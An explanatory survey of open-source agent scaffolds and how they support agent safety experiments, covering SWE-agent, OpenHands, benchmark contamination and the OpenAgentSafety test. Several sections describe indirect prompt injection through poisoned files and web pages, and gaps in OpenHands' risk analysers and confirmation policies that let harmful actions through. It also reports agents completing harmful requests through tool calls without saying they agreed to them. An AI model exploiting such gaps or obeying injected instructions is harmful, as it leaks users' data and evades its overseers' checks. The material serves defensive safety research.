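# Open agent scaffolds from universities as infrastructure for agent safety research

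## What an agent scaffold is and why university groups came to share a few

An agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the software that lets the model act. On its own, a language model takes in text and returns text; it cannot open a file, run a program or click a button on a web page. The scaffold adds a loop that calls the model repeatedly, tools that carry out the actions the model specifies, prompts that describe the task, a memory of earlier steps, and limits on the run's length or cost.

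Agents raise safety questions that chatbots do not, because an agent's bad output can delete a database or move money. Researchers need a working agent to study those questions by experiment. From 2024 on, many university groups took one from a few open projects: SWE-agent and OpenHands for programming, BrowserGym for websites, and CAMEL, MetaGPT and AutoGen for several agents working together.

### One turn of the loop

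Suppose a small Python project has a function that averages a list of numbers. The function crashes on an empty list, so one test fails. A user asks the agent to get the tests passing.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, which explain the available commands and the reply format, followed by the user's request. The model replies with text, which might be a remark that it makes sense to look at the failure first, then a command that runs the tests. This text has no effect on the project until the scaffold parses it, finding the part in the agreed format and converting it into an action. When a reply contains no usable action, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) sends the model an error message and asks again until it gets a valid reply.

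If the command is valid, the scaffold runs it, normally inside a container, an isolated operating system that researchers can discard afterwards. The scaffold captures whatever the command prints, which is called the observation. In this example, the observation includes the name of the failing test and the line where the division by zero occurred. The scaffold adds the observation to the record, builds the next prompt from the longer record and calls the model again. Over the next four turns, the model might ask to see the file, replace two lines, rerun the tests and issue the command that ends the run. The full record of model outputs, actions and observations is called the trajectory, and researchers read it to find out what the agent did.

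The code for this can be short. *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a minimal agent whose central function rebuilds the list of messages from the history, calls the model, and classifies the reply as a signal that the task is over, a shell command, Python code, a browser action, or a plain message to the user.

Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) write the same loop in symbols in *ReAct*. At step *t* the agent has a context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the sequence of observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action from a policy π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ). The model supplies π. The scaffold controls what goes into *c*ₜ and what happens to *a*ₜ, so it has a large influence on what the agent does. SWE-agent, for instance, saves space by shortening every observation older than the last five to a single line. The model may therefore choose an action without seeing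 a warning that appeared ten steps earlier.

### Terms that are easy to confuse

The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a container, a code repository or a copy of a website. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) defines its environment as a tuple ⟨*S*, *A*, *O*, *T*⟩, where *S* is the set of possible states, *A* the actions open to the agent, *O* the observations it can receive, and *T* a rule that gives the next state for each state and action. A separate reward function checks from the sequence of actions and states whether the agent did the task. In the failing-test example, the state is everything on the disk, while the observation is only what the last command printed. An agent can therefore do damage that never appears in its observations, and a safety test that scores only the agent's messages would miss it.

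A scaffold wraps a model to make an agent, and an evaluation harness is separate software that runs the agent on a set of tasks and scores it. The best-known harness in this field belongs to SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from twelve Python projects. The harness applies the agent's changes to the project and then runs the project's tests.

Researchers use the words "scaffold", "harness" and "agent" loosely. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, calls the code around the model a "harness" and treats "scaffold" as a near-synonym. Where it distinguishes the two, "scaffold" means the structural code and "harness" means the finished product that contains it. It also warns that the SWE-bench "harness" is a different kind of object from an agent harness. When researchers report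 that they "changed the harness", they may mean that they altered the agent or the way they scored it. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Agent Frameworks on Code-centric Software Engineering Tasks* (Yin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) notes that some communities reserve "agent" for highly autonomous systems that run for a long time, while others apply it to a fixed workflow with a model inside.

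A multi-agent library is a package for building systems in which several model-driven agents pass messages and tasks to one another. Each agent still runs its own loop. An orchestrator, which may be another agent or just a rule, decides which agent acts next.

Two further terms come from security research. Indirect prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content the agent reads while doing its task. In the example above, an outsider might have put instructions for the agent in a comment in the test file. The scaffold copies the file's contents into the same prompt as the user's request, so the model has to work out which instructions it should follow. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent completes the attacker's goal, so 30 successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 15%. An attack also counts as failed if the agent goes wrong in its task before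 opening the poisoned file, so a low rate can reflect incompetence rather than resistance to attack.

### Who built the scaffolds

The loop in its present form comes from ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. Yao and colleagues let the model write free-text thoughts between its actions. A thought adds to the context for the next step but does not change the environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, their best prompt solved 71% of games, against 45% for the best prompt without thoughts. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia passages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for a model that reasoned without acting.

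Researchers dispute why ReAct helped. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, and finds no benefit from the interleaving itself. This is a serious objection to the original explanation, but it did little to slow the spread of the loop. SWE-agent uses it, and Barbaste and colleagues describe it as the basis of most current agent architectures.

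The multi-agent libraries appeared in 2023. Li, Hammoud and colleagues designed *CAMEL* to have agents cooperate through conversation with little human steering, and the paper's abstract lists the open-source library among its contributions. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) simulates a software company with five roles, from product manager to tester. Each role runs a ReAct-style loop and passes structured documents to the others through a shared message pool. *AutoGen* (2023) is the more general toolkit. According to Microsoft, a developer defines a set of agents and the rules for how each replies to messages. It began as an offshoot of FLAML, a Microsoft library for automated machine learning.

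WebArena, also from 2023, gives web agents four working sites to practise on (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a content management system), along with 812 tasks. Researchers run the sites on their own machines. BrowserGym, which gives many web benchmarks a common interface, followed in March 2024 as part of *WorkArena* (2024), a benchmark of office tasks on ServiceNow's software platform. WebArena is an environment and BrowserGym connects agents to environments, so neither is strictly a scaffold. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (Le Sellier De Chezelles, Gasse and colleagues, 2024) introduced one in AgentLab, a companion package to BrowserGym that comes with a ready-made general web agent.

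The two main coding scaffolds date from 2024. SWE-agent gave the model a small set of purpose-built commands for searching and editing code. OpenHands combines a shell, Python and a browser. It began as OpenDevin, inspired by Devin, which the company Cognition presented as an AI software engineer.

| System | First paper | Builders | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | October 2022 | Princeton University, Google | Both |
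| CAMEL | 2023 | King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) | University |
| WebArena | July 2023 | Carnegie Mellon University (CMU) | University |
| MetaGPT | August 2023 | DeepWisdom, with KAUST and other universities | Both, company-led |
| AutoGen | August 2023 | Microsoft, with Penn State and the University of Washington | Both, company-led |
| BrowserGym | March 2024 | ServiceNow, with Mila (a Montreal research institute), CMU and others | Both, company-led |
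| SWE-agent | 2024 | Princeton University | University |
| OpenHands | July 2024 | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, CMU, Yale, Berkeley, Alibaba, All Hands AI and others | Both |

"University scaffolds" is thus a convenient but only partly accurate label. Three of the eight came from a single university, and companies contributed to the rest. The group of people involved was also small. Shunyu Yao and Karthik Narasimhan co-wrote both the ReAct and SWE-agent papers, while Frank Xu and Graham Neubig of CMU co-wrote the WebArena, OpenHands and 2024 BrowserGym papers. The projects also shared code. OpenHands took file-editing tools from SWE-agent and its browser commands from BrowserGym, which includes WebArena's tasks.

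Funding also came from a mix of government, corporate, nonprofit and university sources. The US National Science Foundation supported both ReAct and SWE-agent, and SWE-agent also received a research award from Oracle. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge computing resources from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, as well as research sponsorship from the Air Force Research Laboratory and a gift from Amazon's cloud business. Qingyun Wu, an AutoGen author, acknowledges funding from a college at Penn State. OpenHands lists Junyang Lin of Alibaba as having sponsored resources. The Center for AI Safety is the only one of these backers that exists to reduce risks from AI, and the work it supported tests whether agents can complete tasks on the web.

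### What a small group gains by sharing

Groups borrow scaffolds because the work lies in everything around the agent's loop: installing the websites or repositories, resetting them between runs, recording what happened, and connecting the agent to each benchmark's own format. The loop itself is short. Barbaste and colleagues describe mini-SWE-agent, a stripped-down relative of SWE-agent, as roughly 100 lines of Python, which a graduate student could write in an afternoon. Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues complain that every new web benchmark came with its own evaluation code, which produced "research silos" with incompatible implementations, so they did the work of connecting agents to benchmarks once.

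Later groups adopted BrowserGym. *FieldWorkArena* (2025), a benchmark of field-work tasks that involve images, video and documents, builds on it, and *WebChoreArena* (2025) ran its tedious web chores through both BrowserGym and another existing scaffold, AgentOccam. Even more people shared the work of building OpenHands. The conference version of *OpenHands* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 186 contributors in under six months of development, more than any single laboratory could hire. The permissive MIT licence lets anyone, including companies, reuse the result.

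For safety work, the sandbox matters at least as much as the hours saved. An experiment on whether an agent will do something harmful has to leave it free to try without letting the attempt hurt anyone. OpenHands starts a fresh container for each task session and runs every action inside it. WebArena's sites run locally, and scripts return them to a fixed starting state. The early alternative was to leave out anything dangerous. In the ReAct experiments, the agent could look things up on Wikipedia but not edit it, and could shop in a simulated store but not spend real money. That precaution is sensible for a study of reasoning, but it prevents the harmful actions that a study of misuse needs to observe.

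Shared code also makes results comparable. Live websites change their content and block automated visitors, so two groups testing on them a month apart may be testing different things. Zhou and colleagues give this as their reason for hosting copies. A stable scaffold likewise keeps the agent's code constant between studies. When Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues ran GPT-4o on WebArena's tasks, it solved 31.4%, up from 23.5% in an earlier study. Because the two studies used very similar agent code but different versions of the model, the researchers could treat the model, rather than the scaffold, as the likely cause. They could not tell whether the model's reasoning had improved or its training data had included the benchmark.

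Published baselines also save money. Wang and colleagues estimated that a full run of SWE-bench would cost about $6,900, and used a 300-task subset instead. The web experiments were cheaper, with listed model fees of roughly $1,030 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across the whole BrowserGym collection. Even so, for the hardest set of tasks, the BrowserGym team reused most of the scores from an earlier paper with a similar agent instead of paying for new runs.

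Sharing also has a drawback, because a scaffold built for all kinds of tasks may do poorly on a particular kind. On AssistantBench, which asks agents to gather information from the open web, the best result with AgentLab's general agent was 6.9%, while the leaderboard's top entry scored 27%. A group that measured dangerous abilities with the general agent alone could badly underestimate them.

### Why closed products could not fill the role

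A laboratory that tests a finished agent sold by a company can see only what goes in and what comes out. If the agent refuses a harmful request, the refusal may come from the model, from a sentence in a hidden prompt or from a filter between the two. The tester cannot remove these one at a time to find out which is responsible, as they easily could with an open scaffold.

Products also change while researchers are studying them. Barbaste and colleagues compared the source code of eight coding agents in April and July 2026 and found that three of their general observations from April needed substantive revision. They could see the changes because they had both versions of the code, whereas someone testing a closed product might notice only that last month's result no longer replicates. A study that deliberately provokes harmful behaviour may also break a product's terms of use, which could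 get the researcher's account closed.

This argument was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Barbaste and colleagues could read the code of Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and Mistral Vibe, the coding agents of OpenAI, Google and Mistral. For Anthropic's Claude Code, they relied on a circulating snapshot of the source, and a parallel study excluded Claude Code because its source was unpublished. By then, however, the university scaffolds already had benchmarks and baselines, and researchers in the field were used to working with them.

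None of those scaffolds began as a safety project. Their builders wanted agents that fix bugs, fill in forms and write software, and they chose environments to match. In December 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues still called the safety evaluation of web agents underexplored, and they warned that attackers could use prompt injection to leak company data or authorise payments. A safety researcher who borrows a browser scaffold can test that attack almost immediately, because the web pages that would carry it are already there. There is no similar ready-made environment for studying a danger that develops over months inside a real organisation. The choice of scaffold may therefore have determined which risks researchers studied.

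The other doubt is how much of a published safety result describes the model and how much describes the scaffold around it. Zhou and colleagues included an instruction in their prompt telling the model to stop if a task looked impossible, and GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the tasks that were possible. When they deleted the instruction, GPT-4's overall success rate rose from 11.70% to 14.41%, but its rate of correctly recognising impossible tasks fell from 77.78% to 44.44%. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of a 300-task set through a plain shell and 18% through SWE-agent's own commands.

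## Choosing a coding scaffold: SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands

SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands can run the same model on the same repository, but they give it different tools, show it different parts of its own history and place different checks between its output and the computer. The choice of scaffold therefore sets some of the conditions of a safety experiment.

The developers tested all three scaffolds on SWE-bench, whose tasks explain many of the design choices. For each task, the agent gets the text of a GitHub issue and the project's code from before the issue was fixed, but it never sees the tests that will score its changes. Some of these tests failed before the human fix, while others passed both before and after it. A task counts as solved only if every test passes after the agent's changes. The SWE-bench team also maintains two smaller sets: Lite, with 300 tasks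 selected to make evaluation cheaper, and Verified, with 500 tasks that human reviewers checked.

### SWE-agent: commands designed for a model

A Linux shell has no simple command for replacing a few lines in the middle of a file, and it gives no warning when an edit breaks the code. Yang and colleagues found that models struggled with both problems. To address them, they designed an agent-computer interface, which consists of the commands a scaffold offers the model and the format in which it reports the results. They treat the model as a new kind of software user. It works poorly with commands that have dozens of options, and it cannot skim past irrelevant output as a person would, because everything in the prompt takes up space and may distract it.

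SWE-agent has three search commands. `find_file` searches for file names, while `search_file` and `search_dir` search for a string in one file or a whole directory. Each returns at most 50 results. If there are more, the model gets only a suggestion to write a narrower query. The `open` command shows up to 100 lines of a file, with line numbers and a count of the lines hidden above and below. The model can scroll this window or jump to a given line.

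To change the file, the model calls `edit` with a start line, an end line and the replacement text. A linter, a program that checks code for mistakes such as bad indentation, then inspects the result. If it finds a serious error, SWE-agent discards the edit, shows the model the error and the code before and after, and asks for another attempt. Otherwise, the viewer immediately displays the updated lines. In 51.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's runs on the full benchmark, at least one edit failed. An attempt at editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance fell to 57.2% after one failure.

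SWE-agent collapses all but the last five observations, which removes outdated views of files but also affects tests of indirect prompt injection. If the agent reads a malicious instruction in a file on turn 3, the instruction will be gone from the prompt by turn 9, unless the model repeated it in its own text. A scaffold that keeps the full history would include the instruction in the prompt on every later turn.

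Yang and colleagues tested which parts of the interface helped by removing or changing them one at a time and running GPT-4 Turbo on Lite. The "demonstration" in these results is a worked example in the prompt.

| Version of the agent | Lite tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Complete SWE-agent | 18.0% |
| Without the demonstration | 16.3% |
| Without search commands | 15.7% |
| Without the linter | 15.0% |
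| With the full history | 15.0% |
| With a 30-line viewer | 14.3% |
| With the whole file in the viewer | 12.7% |
| With search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Without the edit command | 10.3% |
| Shell only, with a demonstration | 11.0% |
| Shell only, without a demonstration | 7.3% |

Adding a tool can hurt an agent's performance. The agent did worse with search commands that showed results one at a time, as many editors for humans do, than with no search commands. The model tended to step through every match, which could use up its budget or context window.

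In their introduction, Yang and colleagues say that SWE-agent solved 10.7 percentage points more tasks than a shell-only agent. SWE-agent had a demonstration in that comparison (18.0%) and the shell-only agent did not (7.3%), so the figure mixes the effect of the interface with that of the demonstration. The gap is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration (18.0% against 11.0%) and 9.0 points when neither does. The 64% relative improvement they report elsewhere in the paper uses the 11.0% baseline. The interface still made a large difference, but a matched comparison is the better figure to cite.

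Some of the smaller differences could also be noise. The agent solved nine fewer tasks (3 points) without the linter and five fewer (1.7 points) without the demonstration, and the standard error of an 18% score on 300 tasks is about 2.2 points. Over six runs of the same agent, Yang and colleagues found that the average score varied little but results on individual tasks could change considerably. The evidence for the edit command is therefore much stronger than for the demonstration.

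Yang and colleagues set a spending limit of $4 per task, after which SWE-agent submitted whatever edits existed. The agent finished within the budget in 69% of all runs and 93% of successful ones. They concluded that a larger budget would probably not raise the score much. In a safety test, however, it would be a mistake to count a run that hits the limit as safe behaviour, because it may have ended before the agent reached the malicious file or tempting shortcut that the test is about.

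### mini-SWE-agent: one tool and a list of messages

In July 2025, the team behind SWE-agent released mini-SWE-agent, which drops almost all of this machinery. It solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified at launch. The agent itself is about 100 lines of Python, but *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) puts the complete package, including the code for running models and environments, at about 9,000 lines.

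mini-SWE-agent's only tool is bash, the standard Linux command line. To search a project, the model has to write a `grep` command, and to change a file, it has to use ordinary shell utilities. Each step appends to a list of messages, and the model receives the entire list on the next turn, so the trajectory that a researcher reads is exactly what the model received. With SWE-agent, the researcher would first have to work out which observations the scaffold had collapsed.

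Each command also runs in its own process, so changing directory in one command does not affect the next. This is a minor inconvenience, but it avoids a long-lived shell session, which can hang or end up in a strange state. It also makes containment simple to add, because the researcher only has to replace the function that runs commands locally with one that runs them inside a container.

Containment is essential with mini-SWE-agent, whose only safety controls, according to Barbaste and colleagues, are cost and step limits. No component inspects a command before it runs, and the agent's single tool, bash, can delete files, download programs or send data to another machine. A researcher who wants to observe a model without safety layers may prefer this, provided that the environment can contain any damage.

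The SWE-bench team uses mini-SWE-agent to compare models. Its original leaderboard accepted any system, from a simple loop to elaborate software that made several attempts and reviewed them, so a high score could reflect a good model or a good scaffold. On the "bash only" leaderboard, every model gets the same prompt and loop. The team says it does not tune this setup for higher scores, but warns that results from versions 1 and 2 of the scaffold may not be comparable.

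Testing every model in the same scaffold is fair in one sense, but the scaffold still affects the results. With bash alone, a model trained extensively on shell commands has an advantage over one that works better with a dedicated editor. The results rank models on solving problems through bash, and the ranking may differ in another scaffold.

The latest scores come from *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by the model-testing company Vals AI. As of September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the top score, solving 97.0% of Verified with mini-SWE-agent, followed by DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. The best score in the SWE-bench team's own February run was 76.8%, from Claude Opus 4.5. Vals AI no longer tests new models on the benchmark because scores have saturated.

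These results suggest that SWE-agent's special commands mostly compensated for weaknesses of 2024 models. The SWE-agent team has concluded that newer models do not need much of what it built. Results from larger scaffolds support this. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 76.6% on Verified for Claude Opus 4.5, almost identical to the 76.8% it achieved with mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI also ran some models in commercial coding agents. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 solved 82.6% with mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. However, the commercial agents were much faster and cheaper (Claude Code took about two minutes per task, compared to more than nine with mini-SWE-agent), so they may have scored lower partly because they did less work.

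Interfaces still seem to matter. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which software automatically improved a bash-only scaffold until it solved 71.9% of Verified. The gains came from added tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that sits between the model and its tools), while changing the system prompt alone did not help.

Verified tasks are also short. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) has agents develop a codebase through a sequence of dependent milestones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.03% in OpenHands and 36.29% in Claude Code. Agents did well on individual milestones but scored lower on the full sequence because errors accumulated. mini-SWE-agent might do worse on such work, since its growing message list would eventually exceed the model's context window.

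Two scaffolds could fix the same number of bugs but differ in safety, for example in whether the model still sees an earlier warning or whether a person has to approve a dangerous command.

### Why Lite and Verified scores do not compare

SWE-agent scored 18% on SWE-bench Lite in 2024, and mini-SWE-agent scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025. Because the benchmarks and the models both differ, the gap between these scores should not be read as progress.

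SWE-bench Lite concentrates on self-contained bug fixes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how Verified was created to remove unfair tasks. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems for vague descriptions and for tests that would reject correct solutions, and 500 problems were kept. An agent can therefore lose points on Lite for failing tasks that Verified's reviewers would have removed. Measuring how an agent's score changes between the two sets requires running the same agent on both.

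Even two scores on SWE-bench Verified may cover different tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its systems, and notes that OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. An agent that solved 80% of 477 tasks but failed the other 23 would score 76.3% on all 500.

Verified has a more serious problem with high scores. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and judged that about 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. Some tests required a function name that the issue never mentioned. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 tasks, so if the tests are unchanged, it must pass at least 67 of the flawed ones. OpenAI's evidence suggests that models do this by remembering the original fixes, though they could also be guessing unstated requirements very well.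 GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of the fixes, and in one run GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to a parameter introduced in a later release of the Django web framework. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026.

Contamination affects safety studies that use SWE-bench repositories as a realistic setting. An agent that remembers the fix might go straight to the right lines and never open the file where the researcher placed an attack. The attack success rate would then be low because of contamination. Researchers could catch this by checking the trajectories to see whether the agent opened the file, or avoid it by using new or private code.

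### OpenHands: a shell, a browser and other agents

OpenHands offers a far wider range of actions. It is built around an event stream, a chronological record of every action and observation, including user messages. In the original design by Wang and colleagues, the runtime carries out actions in a Docker container. A small server inside the container passes each action to a bash shell, a Python session or a Chromium browser and returns the output.

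OpenHands can install this server in any container image. A researcher who has built a fake company's file system, for example, can place the agent inside it without rewriting the scaffold. The user's chosen workspace folder needs care because OpenHands mounts it into the container, where the agent can change its files.

The default agent in OpenHands, CodeActAgent, acts by writing shell commands or Python rather than choosing from a long list of tools, and it can define a new function if no suitable one exists. Wang and colleagues supply ready-made functions only for tasks that models find hard to code directly, such as replacing certain lines in a file, or that require calling another model, such as reading an image. This flexibility makes scoring harder, because a test that looks for calls to a deletion tool would miss a deletion written as two lines of Python. The scorer therefore has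 to inspect the files themselves.

In 2024, CodeActAgent had limited browsing ability but could delegate web tasks to a specialist called BrowsingAgent. OpenHands then came with more than ten agents, so "used OpenHands" alone does not identify a paper's scaffold. The name has since become even less specific, because Barbaste and colleagues found that, as of July 2026, OpenHands could also host Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI in place of its own agent.

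The OpenHands developers rebuilt the agent core in 2025 as the Software Agent SDK (software development kit), a package that other programs can build on. They call the new architecture V1 and the old one V0. The most important change for safety work is that V1 runs the agent and its tools directly on the user's machine unless the developer requests a container, whereas V0 ran every tool call inside one. Wang and colleagues made this change because the agent and the sandbox could crash separately and corrupt a session, and because many newer tools assume access to local files and credentials. But a researcher who is used to V0 and keeps the new default could accidentally run a misuse experiment on their own laptop without a container.

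V1 makes experiments easier to reproduce. V0 had more than 140 configuration fields, and two runs with identical parameters could still diverge. In V1, the configuration stays fixed during a run, and the scaffold saves every event to a log from which researchers can replay the session. When the history grows too long, a condenser replaces older events with a summary, which can cut model costs by up to half. The log keeps the original events and records which ones the condenser removed, so researchers can still reconstruct what the model saw.

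A study that uses OpenHands should give the version number, because the version can affect a model's score. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.0% of SWE-bench Verified in both V0 and V1, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 64.6% in V0 to 72.8% in V1. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to V1's support for Sonnet 4.5's extended thinking.

### Which OpenHands safety layers were on?

OpenHands has several safety layers that researchers can turn on, turn off or replace separately. One is a security policy, included in the system prompt by default, that tells the model how to judge the risk of its actions. OpenHands' current guide, *Security & Action Confirmation*, shows this policy in the prompt of an agent with no other security component attached. A run that appears to have no safety layers may therefore still include an instruction that makes the model more careful.

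A security analyser rates each proposed action as low, medium, high or unknown risk. The default analyser adds a risk field to the tools, and the model under test fills it in while writing the action, so it rates its own actions. According to the OpenHands architecture documentation, the rating requires no additional model call, and the SDK paper describes the same mechanism, although the guide mentions a separate model. An injected instruction that gets the model to do something harmful might also get it to rate the action as low risk. A demonstration in the guide shows how easily text can influence the rating. Its prompt tells the model to print a harmless greeting and label it high risk.

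OpenHands also has analysers that do not use a model. One searches for known warning signs, such as a command that deletes everything in a directory. Another applies rules to combinations of actions, such as downloading a program and immediately running it. An ensemble can run several analysers together and take the highest rating. These checks are fast and predictable, but they miss threats their patterns do not cover, and they ignore anything beyond 30,000 characters in a field. They also do not check tool calls that a developer's code makes outside the agent's loop.

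The analyser rates actions, while the confirmation policy determines whether the agent pauses before every action, none, or only risky ones. Under the risk-based policy, the agent pauses by default when the rating is high or unknown. Developers have to set the analyser and the policy separately, so an analyser can rate every action without preventing any. Users also had to switch these features on in V0, according to OpenHands' older *Security* guide, so an early study that does not mention them probably ran without them.

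In experiments, there is usually nobody present to approve an agent's actions, so the result of an attack can also depend on how the researcher's script handles confirmation requests. Suppose a poisoned web page leads the same model to prepare the same command, which uploads a private file, under three different setups. If the policy never asks for confirmation, the attack succeeds. If the policy is risk-based, the model rates the upload as high risk, and the script rejects all such requests, the attack fails. If the script instead approves all requests, the attack succeeds, even though the researcher could truthfully report that confirmation was on.

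Secret masking can change a result in a similar way. OpenHands keeps a registry of passwords and access keys and replaces them with placeholders when they appear in a tool's output. If a researcher registers a fake password there to test whether the agent will reveal it, the masking may prevent a leak the model would otherwise have caused. A fake password in an ordinary file would be a better test of the model.

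To be usable, a report of an OpenHands experiment needs to give the version and the agent, say whether a container was used, reproduce the security prompt, and name the analysers and the confirmation policy. It should also explain how the script answered confirmation requests and whether secrets were masked. It makes sense to turn off as many security layers as possible when studying the model, and to match a real configuration when studying OpenHands as people use it. Wang and colleagues warn that even the full set of layers cannot guarantee safety, because model-based risk ratings are inconsistent and can be manipulated.

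### Matching the scaffold to the question

The SWE-agent team recommends mini-SWE-agent as the default and SWE-agent for experiments with different tools or ways of processing the history. This is reasonable advice for safety research too, but OpenHands is the better choice when the risk involves a browser, delegation or human approval. The costs below come from different models and tasks, so they show only the rough scale of spending.

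| | SWE-agent | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable research question | Does a change in tools or memory alter the agent's behaviour? | How do models differ under the same minimal conditions? | How does an agent behave with a browser, other agents or approval steps? |
| Tools exposed | Search, file viewer, linted editor and shell | bash | Shell, Python, file editor, browser, delegation and custom tools |
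| Built-in safety layers | Sandbox and cost limit; the linter catches coding errors, not harmful actions | Cost and step limits; optional container | Security prompt, analysers, confirmation policies and secret masking; container optional in V1 |
| Ease of modification | Good for swapping tools and history processors | Very good; the agent is short enough to rewrite | Good for adding components, but the codebase is large |
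| Logging | Trajectory, though the model sees only shortened versions of older observations | Trajectory identical to the model's input | Replayable event log that records what the condenser removed |
| Cost | $1.67 per solved Lite task (GPT-4 Turbo, 2024) | $0.10 to $1.29 per Verified task (top three models, 2026) | $100 to $1,000 per benchmark evaluation (V1) |

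## Building a safety test on an existing scaffold

A coding scaffold supplies an agent and a container to run it in, but not a confidential document to leak, a colleague who asks for it, or a way to check whether the agent sent it. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2026) added these parts to OpenHands. The test, built at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, gives the agent office work and checks whether it causes harm along the way. Most of the software came from existing projects, which makes it a good example to follow step by step.

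### From a coding agent to a simulated office

The first step was to choose the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues took OpenHands with its usual tools, all running inside a container.

The second step was to set up office websites for the agent to use. The team took these from TheAgentCompany, a 2024 benchmark of workplace tasks that includes local copies of office software, reusing OwnCloud for file sharing, GitLab for code and Plane for tracking issues. The benchmark already worked with OpenHands, whose *The Agent Company* folder explains how to run the tasks with an OpenHands agent.

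The third step was to add colleagues and customers using Sotopia, a framework for simulating social interaction between language models. Each one is GPT-4o with a persona, a goal that the agent cannot see and a hint about how to pursue it. In one task, a sales director called Mark wants the agent to delete two departments from a budget spreadsheet, which he has no clearance to do. His hint is to call the result a "preview version" and play down how permanent the deletion is.

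OpenHands and Sotopia had no way to exchange messages, so the team added an interface to Sotopia that outside agents can connect to. They also gave OpenHands a tool, ChatNPC, that sends a message to one colleague or to all of them and returns the reply. The agent could have used a chat website instead, but an agent that was bad at browsing would then have failed before reaching the conversation.

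The largest new part was a set of 80 seed tasks, which the team wrote by hand, each with its own scoring script. They cover eight categories of risk: compromised computer security, lost or corrupted data, breaches of privacy, unsafe code execution, financial loss, malicious content, legal violations and harmful decisions. The tasks also vary in who means harm. In some the user does, and in others only a colleague does. There are also tasks where nobody means harm but the agent has to be careful, for example by reading a calendar script before running it, because the script also deletes files.

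The authors then prompted GPT-4o to vary the seeds by writing three to five new tasks that kept the same unsafe action but changed the setting, the files and the people. They checked every task by hand and ended up with 356.

These 356 tasks carry less information than 356 unrelated ones, because a model that fails one version of a seed will probably fail the others. For a measured rate of 50%, the standard error would be about 2.6 percentage points if all 356 tasks were independent. If all versions of a seed had the same outcome, there would be only 80 independent observations and the standard error would be about 5.6 points. The true figure is in between, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

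The last step was to package each task as a container image that holds the starting files, the task description, the colleagues' instructions and the scoring script. Running all the tasks with one model took 24 to 30 hours on three rented cloud machines without graphics processors. OpenHands has since added OpenAgentSafety to its collection of benchmarks, so a new group does not have to rebuild any of this.

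### Scoring the final state and scoring the trajectory

The scoring scripts run after the agent has finished. Each one checks the files, databases and websites for a particular unsafe outcome, such as a missing protected file, and returns 1 if it finds that outcome and 0 otherwise. These rule-based scripts take little compute and always give the same score for the same final state. Rule-based scoring is also common, and *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found it in 28 of 40 benchmarks that test agents' behaviour.

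A rule-based script that checks the final state cannot detect a failed attempt, because the attempt leaves that state unchanged. It also misses harm in a form the programmer did not expect. If the script looks for a stolen file in one folder and the agent puts it in another, the run scores as safe. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had to revise their scripts several times after seeing what agents did.

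For this reason they also used GPT-4.1 as a judge. It receives a description of the unsafe behaviour and the agent's trajectory, and picks one of four labels: the agent failed before it reached the unsafe part of the task, it behaved safely, it began or agreed to the unsafe behaviour without finishing, or it completed it. The judge can therefore recognise failed attempts at the unsafe behaviour. It can also distinguish an agent that refused from one that failed before it reached the unsafe part, while the scripts return 0 for both.

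The judge, GPT-4.1, was rather inaccurate. Two human experts, who agreed with each other 94% of the time, labelled a sample of 100 GPT-4o trajectories. They found unsafe behaviour in 71.7%, while GPT-4.1 found it in 35.9%, and its labels differed from theirs on 39.1% of trajectories. The judge often missed cases where the agent called tools to carry out a harmful request without ever saying that it agreed to it. It also treated error messages, such as a failed login, as a sign that the whole task had failed, even when the agent later got past the error.

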